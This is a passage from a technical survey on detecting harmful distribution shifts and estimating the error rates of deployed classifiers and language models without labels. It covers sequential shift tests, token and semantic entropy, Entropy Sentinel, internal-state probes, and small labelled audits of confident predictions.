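In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. This can be easier than predicting the label, because the second model only has to identify the kinds of input on which the first does badly. They use labelled source data to choose a cut-off above which the second model's prediction flags an input as a likely error. The cut-off is set to catch as many errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. They rely on these flags rather than on the size of the predictions.

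Suppose that 20% of the model's source predictions are wrong and the second model flags 18% of all predictions, of which 15 percentage points are errors and 3 are not. In deployment, the share of flagged predictions rises to 30%. The operator can't see how many of these are wrong, but if false flags still make up at most 3% of all predictions, then

$$P_t(\text{wrong}) \;\ge\; P_t(\text{flagged}) - P_0(\text{flagged and right}) = 30\% - 3\% = 27\% .$$

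The error rate must have risen from 20% to at least 27%. Amoukou and colleagues subtract a margin for sampling error that holds at all times, which makes this a sequential test. The test can't signal until flags exceed 23% of predictions. A more sensitive version compares the 27% with the 15% of source predictions that were both flagged and wrong, so it can signal once flags exceed 18% plus the margins. But its guarantee covers only an increase in flagged errors, which could happen while unflagged errors fall.

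Both guarantees depend on false flags not becoming more common. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, false flags became more common about half the time, usually by less than one percentage point. The researchers argue that a large increase would require a shift specifically toward the few inputs that look risky but aren't. The low-interest loan described earlier caused such a shift by attracting first-time borrowers. The model was unsure about them, but 95% repaid. A second model that had learned to flag short credit histories would raise a false alarm. The test can also miss a real rise in errors. The second model has no basis for flagging confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, and controlling false alarms doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything.

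The experiments covered thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular datasets. The researchers trained models with part of the data missing, then gradually put it back. The second models predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variance. Even so, the more sensitive test detected 83% of the shifts it detected when given the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the researchers averaged the second model's predictions instead of counting flags, the detection rate was 67%, and 41% of alarms were false.

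In a more realistic test on US census data, Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then applied them to other states and years. The alarm detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 predictions after they began, and only 2% of its alarms were false. An operator could therefore take an alarm seriously, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

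They suggest that if a two-answer model is well calibrated, its own probability could replace the second model, and predictions near 0.5 would count as flags. This amounts to running a sequential test on margin density.

### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Another group of alarms measures disagreement between models. Cerqueira and colleagues train a "student" to imitate the deployed model and signal when the two disagree more often than before. Later methods are meant to signal only when accuracy has fallen. One, Detectron, trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on the new batch. It raises an alarm if the classifiers can easily do both.

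Amoukou and colleagues compared Detectron with their own test on health-survey data in which nothing changed for the first 1,300 cases. Detectron raised a false alarm 66% of the time on batches of 100 cases and 88% of the time on batches of 1,000. On larger batches that included shifts, it detected at least 96% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own test detected between 40% and 74%, with at most 4% false alarms. They also describe how Detectron can fail when the deployed model is perfect. If the inputs move to a region without training data, a flexible classifier can disagree with the deployed model there without penalty, whether or not the deployed model is right.

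*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that doesn't require training new classifiers. The deployed model's last layer gives a distribution of possible scores for each input. D3M draws scores for a batch of inputs, picks each answer at random according to the resulting probabilities, and calculates how often these answers differ from the model's usual ones. It repeats this many times and records the highest disagreement rate. It does the same for many batches of source data, and signals when the rate for a new batch is higher than, say, 95% of the source rates. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift and the true labels, D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones. They also report few false alarms on harmless shifts in tests that included hospital data.

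D3M resembles ordinary uncertainty monitoring because an answer drawn at random from the model's probabilities differs from the top answer with a probability of one minus the confidence. D3M can also rescale the probabilities, and taking the highest disagreement rate raises the result slightly. In the low-interest loan example, average disagreement would rise from about 5% to 25% with no increase in errors. Such a case must fall outside D3M's assumptions, but an operator can't confirm that it does without labels.

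*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) presents CALD, a later method from the same lead author. It monitors tabular foundation models, which read a labelled table and predict new rows without further training. For each new batch, CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to predict correctly on a small labelled set of familiar cases and to predict differently from before on the new batch. These aims conflict when the batch is familiar, which raises the loss on the labelled set, but they hardly interfere when it is unfamiliar. CALD therefore signals when that loss is unusually low compared with the losses from $K$ familiar batches.

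If the data haven't changed and all settings are fixed in advance, the probability of a false alarm on one batch is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, or 6% with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 99$ familiar batches. The guarantee applies to a single check, so the risk adds up over repeated checks. On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off between raising alarms on harmful shifts and avoiding them on harmless ones. But for these results, the researchers chose a learning rate for each case using data they knew had shifted, and the guarantee doesn't cover settings chosen this way.

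Their theorem about detection applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition didn't hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it. The conflict between the two aims did weaken under shift on nine of the ten, as their explanation predicts. They attribute this to the model being less sure of its answers on unfamiliar data. If they are right, CALD too would treat a batch of confident errors as familiar data.

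After an alarm, the operator still has to find out how the change has affected the model. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose reproducing the change on older, labelled data and measuring the error rate there. They distinguish changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs. A sudden rise in zero balances, for example, could come from poorer customers or a broken database query, and these can affect accuracy differently. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of both the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. But because the labels come from the older data, this approach can't detect a change in how inputs relate to labels.

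## Reading entropy in language models

A language model returns a set of probabilities for every token it writes, while a classifier returns one set per input. An answer of 300 tokens therefore comes with 300 entropy values, which an operator has to reduce to a single score. The same answer can also be worded in many ways, and entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several wordings, even if they all mean the same thing.

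### Token entropy

*Token entropy* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. A vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more, but services that reveal probabilities do so only for the likeliest ones, often 20 at most. The operator therefore computes a truncated sum at each position $t$,

$$\tilde H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_{t,i} \log_2 p_{t,i},$$

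where $p_{t,i}$ is the probability of the $i$-th likeliest token.

Calculating entropy from 20 tokens instead of the full vocabulary makes little difference. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) repeated their calculations with the full vocabulary for one small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones changed by less than 0.01 for the average, the maximum and most other summaries of the entropy values.

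A limit of five tokens is riskier because the truncated score can fall as the model becomes less sure. If the model spreads its probability evenly over five tokens, the entropy and the top-five sum are both 2.3 bits. With an even spread over 20 tokens, the entropy rises to 4.3 bits but the top-five sum drops to 1.1. An operator can spot such cases by also logging the total probability of the revealed tokens, which falls from 1 to 0.25 in this example.

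Token entropy can also be high because a model has several ways to word the same answer. A model asked for the capital of France might start with "Paris" or "The", each with probability 1/2. The first token then has an entropy of 1 bit, although both openings lead to the same answer. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) warns that this "benign variability" makes token entropy a poor measure of uncertainty about the reasoning itself.

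Token entropy still carries some information about errors. *Lost in Stories* (2026) looked for contradictions in long stories written by two Qwen3 models. In the passages with errors, average entropy was 12% higher than in the whole text for one model and 19% higher for the other. The paper recommends a check whenever local entropy exceeds a threshold, but a difference between averages doesn't show how many of those checks would be unnecessary.

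### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. The operator samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If seven of ten answers name Paris, however worded, and three name Lyon, semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten name Paris, it is zero. According to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), the measure detects errors well across tasks, but it requires several generations per question and a way to compare their meanings.

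Semantic entropy is known to miss errors that the model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same as that answer. Semantic entropy is then zero, as it is for a right answer that never varies. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites the resulting AUROCs for semantic entropy as 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on self-consistent ones.

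Althoubi's own experiments suggest that reasoning before answering makes the gap wider. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each problem on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For example, if a model gives one wrong answer four times and another twice, the measure is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47.

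Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), typically by about 0.13. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77 for the larger model. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. It therefore leaves fewer errors, but those that remain are more likely to repeat and so are harder to detect from disagreement.

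For the smaller Qwen3 model, a high log-probability for the final answer correlated with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. An operator who switches reasoning on therefore can't keep the old thresholds.

### Estimating accuracy with Entropy Sentinel

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro wanted to estimate a model's accuracy on a whole group of questions, not to find individual errors. They tested nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks. A second language model marked the answers against reference solutions and agreed with human judgment in 99% of 1,000 checked cases.

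Their method, Entropy Sentinel, needs only one run of the model per question:

1. Record the top 20 token probabilities at each position and compute the truncated entropies.
2. Reduce the entropies to a short list of statistics. The main version uses ten: the maximum, mean and standard deviation, five percentiles, and two measures of the distribution's shape. The longest version has 17, including the sum of the entropies and several scores based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens.
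3. Train a small classifier on labelled answers from a few benchmarks to predict the probability $\hat P(x)$ that an answer $x$ is right.
4. Average these probabilities over an unlabelled group $D$ to estimate its accuracy:

$$\hat A(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \hat P(x).$$

The last step is to compute the average-confidence estimate using the classifier's probability instead of the model's own. This estimate is right on average if the classifier is calibrated on the new group.

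Memoli Buffa and Del Corro chose two pairs of training benchmarks in advance. One pair covered a wide range of difficulty, from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench), and the other had two benchmarks of medium difficulty (MATH and SciBench). They also tried every combination of one to four training benchmarks. The table gives the average error on unseen benchmarks for the two pairs, and the median error over all single benchmarks and over all combinations of four. An error of 0.10 means the estimated accuracy was off by ten percentage points. The last column shows results from a separate test on chat, described below.

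| Model | Easy and hard pair | Medium pair | Any one benchmark | Any four | Chat correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
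| Ministral-3 8B | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Ministral-3 3B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.22 |

With labels from only one benchmark, the typical error was 20 to 27 points, which is too large to be useful. With four, it was 6 to 16 points. But the choice of benchmarks mattered more than their number. Across all nine models, the easy and hard pair had a median error of 0.087, about the same as the best set of four (0.086). The worst set of four, made up entirely of hard benchmarks, had an error of 0.191. Training only on hard questions gives a classifier few examples of right answers with low entropy, so its probabilities are inaccurate on easier questions.

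The medium pair's estimates were less accurate but mostly ranked the benchmarks just as well. For Gemma-3 12B, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy was 0.98 with the medium pair and 0.97 with the other pair. An operator could have used either pair to find the model's weakest subjects, but the medium pair's estimates were off by 13 points on average.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tested a simpler method, applying ATC to each statistic separately with a threshold that matched the known error rate on the training benchmarks. Using the highest token entropy in each answer, ATC had a median error of 0.08 over all training combinations, compared with 0.13 for the classifier. On the easy and hard pair, both had an error of 0.09. But when ATC used the average entropy, probably the most obvious choice, its error was 0.15. ATC also requires labels that are either right or wrong, while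 the classifier's approach can use graded scores too.

#### Chat quality

The second test used real user requests in 11 categories, such as creative writing. These requests have no reference answers, so another language model, GPT-5.4-Mini, rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers trained on ten categories at a time and predicted the average rating of the eleventh.

On chat, predicted and actual ratings had a correlation between 0.79 and 0.91 for four of the nine models. For the other five, the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Ministral-3 3B had a correlation of −0.22, even though its error on the science benchmarks was among the smallest. With only 11 categories, even the best result is imprecise (the 95% interval for Phi-3.5-mini runs from 0.68 to 0.98).

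The most informative statistics also differed between the science questions and chat. On the science questions, the sum of the entropies was among the best for telling right answers from wrong ones. On chat, its correlation with Phi-3.5-mini's ratings was only 0.14, while the average entropy's correlation was 0.91 in absolute value. For three of the four successful models, response length alone was a much weaker predictor than the entropy statistics, so the rating model's known preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the result. But the method predicts that model's ratings, including any other biases in them.

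### Group averages and single answers

In the science test, how well the classifier separated right from wrong answers within a benchmark was almost unrelated to how well it estimated that benchmark's accuracy. Separation explained less than 1% of the variation in estimation error for the easy and hard pair, and about 10% for the medium pair.

For example, the classifier might give every answer to a school problem a 0.9 probability of being right and every answer to an olympiad problem 0.3. If 90% and 30% of the answers are right, respectively, the average score in each group equals its accuracy, so both accuracy estimates are exact. But the scores within each group are all tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the operator can't use them to tell which answers are wrong.

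More realistic scores vary from answer to answer, some too high and some too low. This noise would ruin a ranking of individual answers, but averaging over hundreds of answers cancels most of it. Averaging doesn't remove an error shared by the whole group. If the classifier's scores are ten points too high on every chemistry question, the estimate for chemistry will be too, however many questions the operator adds. Shared errors like this probably make up most of the remaining error in the science test.

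That test also involved a change of subject, not drift over time. Each benchmark is a fixed set of questions and answers, and difficulty varies widely between them, with average accuracy at 11% on LiveMathBench, 26% on OlympiadBench and far higher on GSM8K. A method with an average error of seven points can tell such benchmarks apart, but it could easily miss a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, unless its estimates are off by the same amount before and after. Because the answers are fixed, the test also leaves out cases where a right answer goes out of date, which doesn't change a frozen model's entropy.

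Entropy can also change when accuracy doesn't. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro point out that entropy depends on the prompt's wording, the answer format, the maximum length and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. They advise retraining the classifier whenever these settings change. An operator should log such changes, because a new prompt template could otherwise look like drift.

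### Low entropy in failing programs

Entropy has been a much worse guide to errors in computer code. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested four open code models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They counted a program as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests, and they computed 17 uncertainty scores. The best score for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, but which score was best varied across models and benchmarks.

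Another test used BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks that rely on software libraries. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of these and QwenCoder 8.2%. For both models, none of the 10% of programs with the lowest entropy passed. If entropy were unrelated to correctness, we would expect about seven of these programs to pass for CodeLlama and nine for QwenCoder. Selecting the programs with the highest average token confidence also yielded no passing programs.

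These are findings about single programs, so they don't by themselves contradict Entropy Sentinel. But Rathnasuriya and Yang also give average token confidence for passing and failing programs, and weighting these by the number of programs gives the batch averages that an operator would see:

| Model | MBPP+: programs that pass | MBPP+: confidence | BigCodeBench: programs that pass | BigCodeBench: confidence |
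|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 46.0% | 0.922 | 6.5% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 66.1% | 0.942 | 20.6% | 0.910 |
| OpenCoder | 71.2% | 0.923 | 23.8% | 0.934 |
| QwenCoder | 65.9% | 0.894 | 8.2% | 0.918 |

For three of the four models, average confidence was higher on BigCodeBench, even though far fewer programs passed. If an operator's users had moved from the first kind of task to the second, the average would have wrongly suggested that the model was making fewer errors. A classifier trained on several entropy statistics might have done better.

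Neither the average nor the product of a program's token probabilities is the probability that the program works. The product is the chance of producing exactly that text, which is about 1% for 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.955. Many other texts would also be correct programs, and a very likely text can contain a fatal mistake.

When Rathnasuriya and Yang converted the scores into calibrated probabilities, the predictions were barely better than assigning every program the benchmark's overall pass rate. They fitted and tested the conversion on the same benchmark, so they didn't test it under a shift in the data.

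Updating a model can also change its entropy. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, roughly halved the average entropy of OpenCoder's failing programs, from 0.475 to 0.240. Entropy fell by a similar amount for passing programs, so it separated the two no better than before. An operator comparing the new version with the old version's baseline would see a large drop in uncertainty but could infer little about errors from it.

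### Signals from inside the model

Rathnasuriya and Yang found that failing programs differed from passing ones in the model's *hidden states*, the internal values from which it computes its output. Other researchers have tried to predict errors from such internal signals, and some have checked whether the predictions stay accurate when the data change.

One signal is how widely the model spreads its attention. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which assigns weights $a_1, \dots, a_T$, summing to 1, to the tokens it draws on. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure the spread as

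$$1 - \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j^2 ,$$

which is 0 if all the weight is on one token and 0.9 if it is spread evenly over ten. They show that further training can more easily change a head whose attention is spread out. Their hypothesis is that an answer that relies on many such heads has less support in the training data and is more likely to be wrong.

Averaged over all heads, this score requires no labels and had an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, compared with 0.646 for token entropy. A probe (here a simple classifier trained on the separate values for each head) reached 0.867 on data like its training data, but did no better than the plain average on other datasets. The average did not beat token entropy on every model; on Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy did best of all the scores that need no training.

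*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares several internal signals on code from two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The baseline is the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether its own program is correct. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether a program passes its tests, with the probe trained on programs in the same programming language or in a different one.

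| Model and score | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, hidden-state probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss, probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, hidden-state probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

After the change of language, the probe lost most of its lead for Qwen3-Coder and all of it for gpt-oss. The probability of "Yes" hardly changed. It came from a separate question about the finished program, so it may be a better signal for code than the entropy of the program's tokens.

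Campos and colleagues also found that the predictors mostly detect hard problems. When they compared only programs written for the same problem, the AUROC after a change of language was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given the problem but no code did as well on familiar languages as one given the program. This is a serious weakness for choosing the best of several programs, but it matters less for monitoring, where much of the purpose is to detect that users are sending harder problems.

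A probe can still fail completely on new data. Campos and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. For Qwen3-Coder, it had an AUROC of 0.70 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.48 on another, which is no better than guessing.

### Access to the leading models

The experiments above used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. Operators of the leading closed models depend on what the provider's interface returns, and providers have been returning less. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked releases up to March 2026:

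| Models | Token probabilities available? | Likeliest tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | No | None |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only in some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | None |
| All Claude models | No | None |

In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports getting no token probabilities from Gemini 3.6 Flash. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists reasoning effort settings from low to maximum, with no option to turn reasoning off. If the same restriction applies to that model, an operator can't compute its token entropy at any of these settings.

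Semantic entropy needs only sampled answers, so it works with any of these models, but it misses errors that a model repeats across samples. Althoubi cites an earlier study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is rough because the samples came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model version. GPT-4.1 is also older and doesn't reason before answering. Althoubi's Qwen3 results suggest that wrong answers from reasoning models are even more likely to agree, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the current leading models.

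Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. Hsiao had ten closed models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources and give a confidence from 0 to 100. Telling the models in the prompt that they had been overconfident in the past reduced calibration error for all ten. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 9.1% to 4.2%, and for GPT-5.4 from 12.7% to 7.1%. An operator can average the stated confidences like any other confidence score, but Hsiao didn't test whether calibration holds when the data change.

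A separate model can also estimate whether an answer is right. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one on responses from seven language models, without using those models' probabilities or internal states. It had an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven models, and it also worked on responses from 13 models it had never seen. Before using its average score to estimate an error rate, an operator would have to check that average against labelled answers from the same model and traffic.

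## Checking the assumption and the estimate with a few labels

Every error estimate made without labels relies on an assumption about how the data have changed, and an operator needs labels to check it. An operator who can label only a few hundred predictions needs to include some that the model is confident about, because labeling the most uncertain ones reveals little about confident errors.

### Label matching compared with confidence

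Koebler and colleagues compared their matching method, which carries old labels forward from batch to batch, with the three confidence-based estimates. They used three artificial two-dimensional datasets: two clusters, two interlocking crescents, and a circle inside a ring. The clusters and crescents rotated by 2° per step for 100 steps, while the inner circle moved sideways. They also rotated handwritten digits by 180° in 20 steps and applied seven kinds of gradually worsening distortion to photographs.

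The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. All the models are neural networks. "Direct matching" links each batch to the source data and skips the batches in between.

| Data | AC | DoC | ATC | Direct matching | Step-by-step matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating moons | 35.3 | 37.0 | 36.8 | 23.2 | 10.2 |
| Sliding circle | 32.4 | 34.7 | 35.3 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
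| Rotating clusters | 44.0 | 44.9 | 43.5 | 46.7 | 30.4 |
| Rotating digits | 49.3 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 21.9 | 9.9 |
| Distorted photographs | 9.5 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 5.4 |

Step-by-step matching had the smallest error in every row, but the estimates it beat on the rotating data were poor. For the digits, the confidence-based estimates were off by about 50 points on average, which is the most that always guessing 50% could be off. On the photographs, matching beat ATC by only about one point. It did worse than ATC on rotated photographs (10.2 points against 5.6) and worse than reweighting the labelled source data on blurred ones (6.1 against 4.6).

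The clusters are the most worrying case because matching was off by 30 points, or 29 with either of two tree-based models, even though the clusters moved slowly. This is probably because the clusters overlap, so each matching links a few points to the wrong cluster, and these mistakes build up over 100 steps. When Koebler and colleagues added some new labels along the way, the error fell to about 3 points.

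Their only test on a real shift used the American yearbook portraits. They trained a network to classify gender on portraits from 1930 to 1934, used the 1935 portraits as the labelled starting batch, and tested the model on portraits up to 2013. Its accuracy hardly changed until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. Matching detected the drop, but the confidence-based estimates did not. Koebler and colleagues point out that around 1980 many male students wore their hair much as female students had around 1930. A model that relies on hair would then make confident errors. But matching needed new labels to track the recovery, so an operator without any would have kept believing that the model was doing badly.

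### Measuring smoothness

The bound on the matching estimate's error depends on $\varepsilon$ and $L$. The distance that the inputs move in a step is $\varepsilon$. An operator can estimate it from unlabelled data by computing the lowest transport cost between consecutive batches. For the portraits, Koebler and colleagues measured this cost on the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. The result tends to be too high, because two random samples differ even if nothing has changed. Computing the cost between two samples from the same month shows how much of it is noise.

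Estimating $L$ requires labels from both batches. Each portrait has one unambiguous label, so the label distributions of a man's portrait and a woman's differ by 1, the largest possible amount. Smoothness then requires $1 \le L_t\, c(x_t, x_{t-1})$ for every such pair with one portrait from each batch. The closest pair, $(x_t^*, x_{t-1}^*)$, gives the strictest requirement:

$$L_t \;\ge\; \hat L_t = \frac{1}{c(x_t^*, x_{t-1}^*)} .$$

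If the closest pair with different labels is 0.5 apart, $L$ is at least 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this step alone adds at least 20 percentage points to the bound.

Labelling more cases can only bring the closest pair closer together, so $\hat L_t$ can rise but not fall. With 20 labels from each batch, the operator compares at most 400 pairs, and with 100 from each, at most 10,000. A high value is therefore a reason to doubt that the shift is smooth, but a low value doesn't show that the shift is smooth, because the unlabelled cases may include a closer pair.

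This estimate doesn't work for outcomes that involve chance, such as loan defaults. Two applicants with the same income and history may have the same probability of default, but one may default while the other repays. They are then at distance zero with different labels, so $\hat L_t$ is infinite even though nothing has changed.

The operator can instead compare default rates among similar applicants. Suppose that in a narrow band of income and credit history, 20 of 400 applicants defaulted last year and 36 of 400 this year. The rate rose by 4 points, from 5% to 9%, and the standard error of that difference is 1.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the applicants in the band are alike in both years, the same inputs now have different label probabilities, and no value of $L$ satisfies the condition. With only 100 applicants in each year, the standard error would be 3.6 points,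 and the same two rates would be weak evidence of a change.

Koebler and colleagues checked their estimates of $\varepsilon$ and $L$ on the portraits. The quantity $(1+\hat L_t)\hat\varepsilon_t$, which limits how far inputs and labels together can move in one step, correlated with the model's loss at 0.86. The accumulated bound correlated with the actual error of the matching estimate at 0.56. They conclude that the two quantities are useful for judging whether a shift is smooth.

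The correlation of 0.86 is weaker evidence than it looks because the distances come from the model's own features. If a man's portrait and a woman's are close together in those features, the model probably gives both the same answer and gets one of them wrong. $\hat L_t$ and the error rate would then rise together whether or not the shift was smooth. The correlation of 0.56 is closer to what an operator needs, but it means the bound accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the estimate's error. The accumulated bound also never falls, so it would correlate with any error that tends to grow over time. A correlation also can't show whether the error stayed below the bound.

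### Labelling when the estimate becomes uncertain

The matching method can also signal when it needs new labels. Let $q_i$ be the probability, according to the inherited labels, that prediction $i$ is wrong. Koebler and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the estimate by the average standard deviation over the $n$ predictions in a batch:

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)} .$$

When $U$ exceeds 0.1, they obtain true labels for the half of the batch with the largest standard deviations, replace the inherited labels with these, and continue. In the earlier example with three borrowers, the inherited labels for the second month give $q_i$ values of 0, 0.5 and 0, so $U$ is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. This is above the threshold, so labelling begins, starting with the borrower on 3,100 dollars, whose inherited labels conflict.

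An operator should use $U$ to decide when to label, not as a margin of error for the estimate, because $U$ doesn't shrink as the batch grows. It reaches 0.1 if a fifth of the cases are split evenly and the rest are certain, but also if every case has a 1% chance of being wrong. With 200 independent cases of the second kind, the error rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points.

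On the moons data, this rule triggered labelling 10 times in 100 steps, with 100 labels each time. Labelling randomly chosen points instead took 22 or 23 rounds to keep $U$ below the threshold. The estimates were about equally accurate, with an average error of 2 to 3 points.

Some of this reduction in labels is automatic, since labelling the cases with the largest standard deviations is the quickest way to lower the average standard deviation. Koebler and colleagues therefore also compared the two strategies using the same number of labels at the same steps. On the clusters, the average error was 2.7 points when they labelled the cases with the largest standard deviations and about 5 points when they chose cases at random.

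They picked the threshold of 0.1 using the artificial data. At 0.2, there were about 5 rounds of labelling and the average error was 3.6 points. At 0.1, there were about 13 rounds and the error was 2.2 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the number of rounds to 57 without improving the estimate. On the photographs, the extra labels helped much less, reducing the error from 5.4 to 4.9 points.

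This way of choosing points has a serious weakness, because the standard deviation is zero wherever the inherited labels agree, even if they are all wrong. On the moons data, the chosen points lay along the boundary between the classes, where the inherited labels conflict. In the earlier example of an operator who matches the circling clusters only every 13 weeks, $U$ is zero even though the model is wrong on every case, so nobody asks for labels.

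Choosing the cases with the lowest confidence has a similar weakness, because it can miss confident errors. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of a classifier trained on light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs, which confidently labels light-furred dogs as cats. Researchers call such errors "unknown unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) argues that methods designed for low-confidence errors can't find them, because the model's output gives no sign of them.

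### Auditing confident predictions

The simplest way to look for confident errors is to label a random sample of the confident predictions. Suppose an operator labels 100 of them and finds no errors. If a share $p$ of all confident predictions is wrong, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3.0\% .$$

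The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate among confident predictions is at most about 3%. For $n$ labels, the limit is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications.

If 9,000 of 10,000 payments received a confident prediction, a 3% limit still allows up to about 270 of those predictions to be wrong. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 labels with no errors, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. One error among 100 labels raises the limit to 4.7%, and two errors raise it to 6.2%.

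Large failures take far fewer labels to find. If an abrupt shift has made 20% of the confident predictions wrong, a random sample of 15 has about a 96% chance of including at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, even a sample of 100 has more than a one-in-three chance of including no errors. A small audit is therefore a good way to detect the sudden failures that entropy can miss, but not slow deterioration.

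Finding an error doesn't prove that the model is overconfident, because even a calibrated model gets 5% of its predictions at 95% confidence wrong. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* recommends looking for places where errors are more common than the confidence implies. The operator should therefore compare the audited error rate with one minus the average confidence of the same group.

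The $3/n$ rule requires a random sample. Complaints and chargebacks cannot replace one because they arise from only some kinds of error. The operator also needs to get the labels in time. An inspector can re-examine a factory part today, but no one can know yet whether a new loan will be repaid. A lender can audit only older loans, so the result describes the model's performance on those.

### Dividing the budget

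An operator can combine audits of confident and contested cases into one estimate of the overall error rate. If group $j$ makes up a share $\pi_j$ of the batch, and a random sample of $n_j$ of its cases has an error rate of $\hat e_j$, then

$$\hat e = \sum_j \pi_j\, \hat e_j, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat e) \approx \sum_j \pi_j^2\,\frac{e_j(1-e_j)}{n_j} .$$

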